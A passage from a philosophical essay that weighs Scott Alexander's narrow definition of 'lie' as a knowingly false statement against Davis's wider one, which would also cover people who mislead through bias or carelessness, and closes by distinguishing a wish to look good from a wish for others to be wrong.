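Critics of wide definitions usually worry that they turn a serious accusation into a trivial one. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this worry in 2019, after some writers had begun to use the word "lie" for false things that people said sincerely because of bias. He thought "lie" should mean only a knowingly false statement. Almost everyone is biased, so if bias counted as lying, calling someone a liar would convey very little. It would also make people much angrier, and they would defend themselves when they might have reconsidered if told only that they may be biased. And each side would use the wider sense only for its opponents.

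Davis answered that if people who trust a man end up misinformed because of what he says, that remains true whatever we call it. His anger would be a reason not to call him a liar to his face, but it doesn't justify defining lying to exclude what he does. Davis added that people can abuse a narrow definition as easily as a wide one. Everybody knows that lying is serious, so liars have a strong reason to call what they do something else. He quoted someone whose employer routinely told customers that it had features it hadn't built, and who suspected that the colleagues responsible never thought of it as lying.

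Davis also argued that the narrow definition may not fit the people we most want to apply it to. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Roderick Long, who made up the word "zaxlebax" and defined it as "a metallic sphere, like the Washington Monument". The monument is a stone obelisk, so the example contradicts the definition. "Lie" would have the same defect if we defined it by a conscious intention to deceive while most of our standard examples were people who say whatever is convenient without checking it. Davis didn't claim to have settled whether most of them are, which is a question for psychologists. He said he too tends to avoid the wider sense of "lie", and prefers words like "misleading" and "distorted" where the intention is hard to establish.

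Alexander replied that consequences are exactly what we should look at. He argued that nobody can discover what "lie" means by examining the world, because people made the language and several ways of dividing things up would fit the facts. He compared choosing a definition to designing a programming language, where the fact that users will keep forgetting a rule is a good objection to it. There are three things to name: intentional deception, unintentional deception and complete honesty. Since most people use "lie" only for the first, and we already have "bias" for the second, he saw no reason to change.

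Alexander seems right that we can use consequences to choose between definitions that fit the facts equally well. But then the consequences of a narrow definition also count, including the excuse it gives people like the young scientist at the Institute.

This worry applies less to the wide claim than to the usage Alexander was attacking. The wide claim doesn't change what "lie" means, and it counts people as dishonest only if they aim at an error, so being biased isn't enough. Davis's reply to Yudkowsky raises a more serious problem. He thinks that whenever we speak, we choose our words at least partly for some purpose other than informing people, if only because we prefer truths that make us look good. If that were enough for dishonesty, everyone would be dishonest whenever they spoke, and calling Ruth dishonest would be useless as a warning.

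But people can want to look good without wanting anyone to be wrong. Someone who mentions that she ran a marathon wants her friends to admire her for something she really did, and her plan works even if they know everything else about her. The man with the cheap car, however, needs his friends not to know about the luxuries. The two remarks look very similar from the outside, so an accusation of dishonesty on the wide claim will often be hard to prove, even when it is true.
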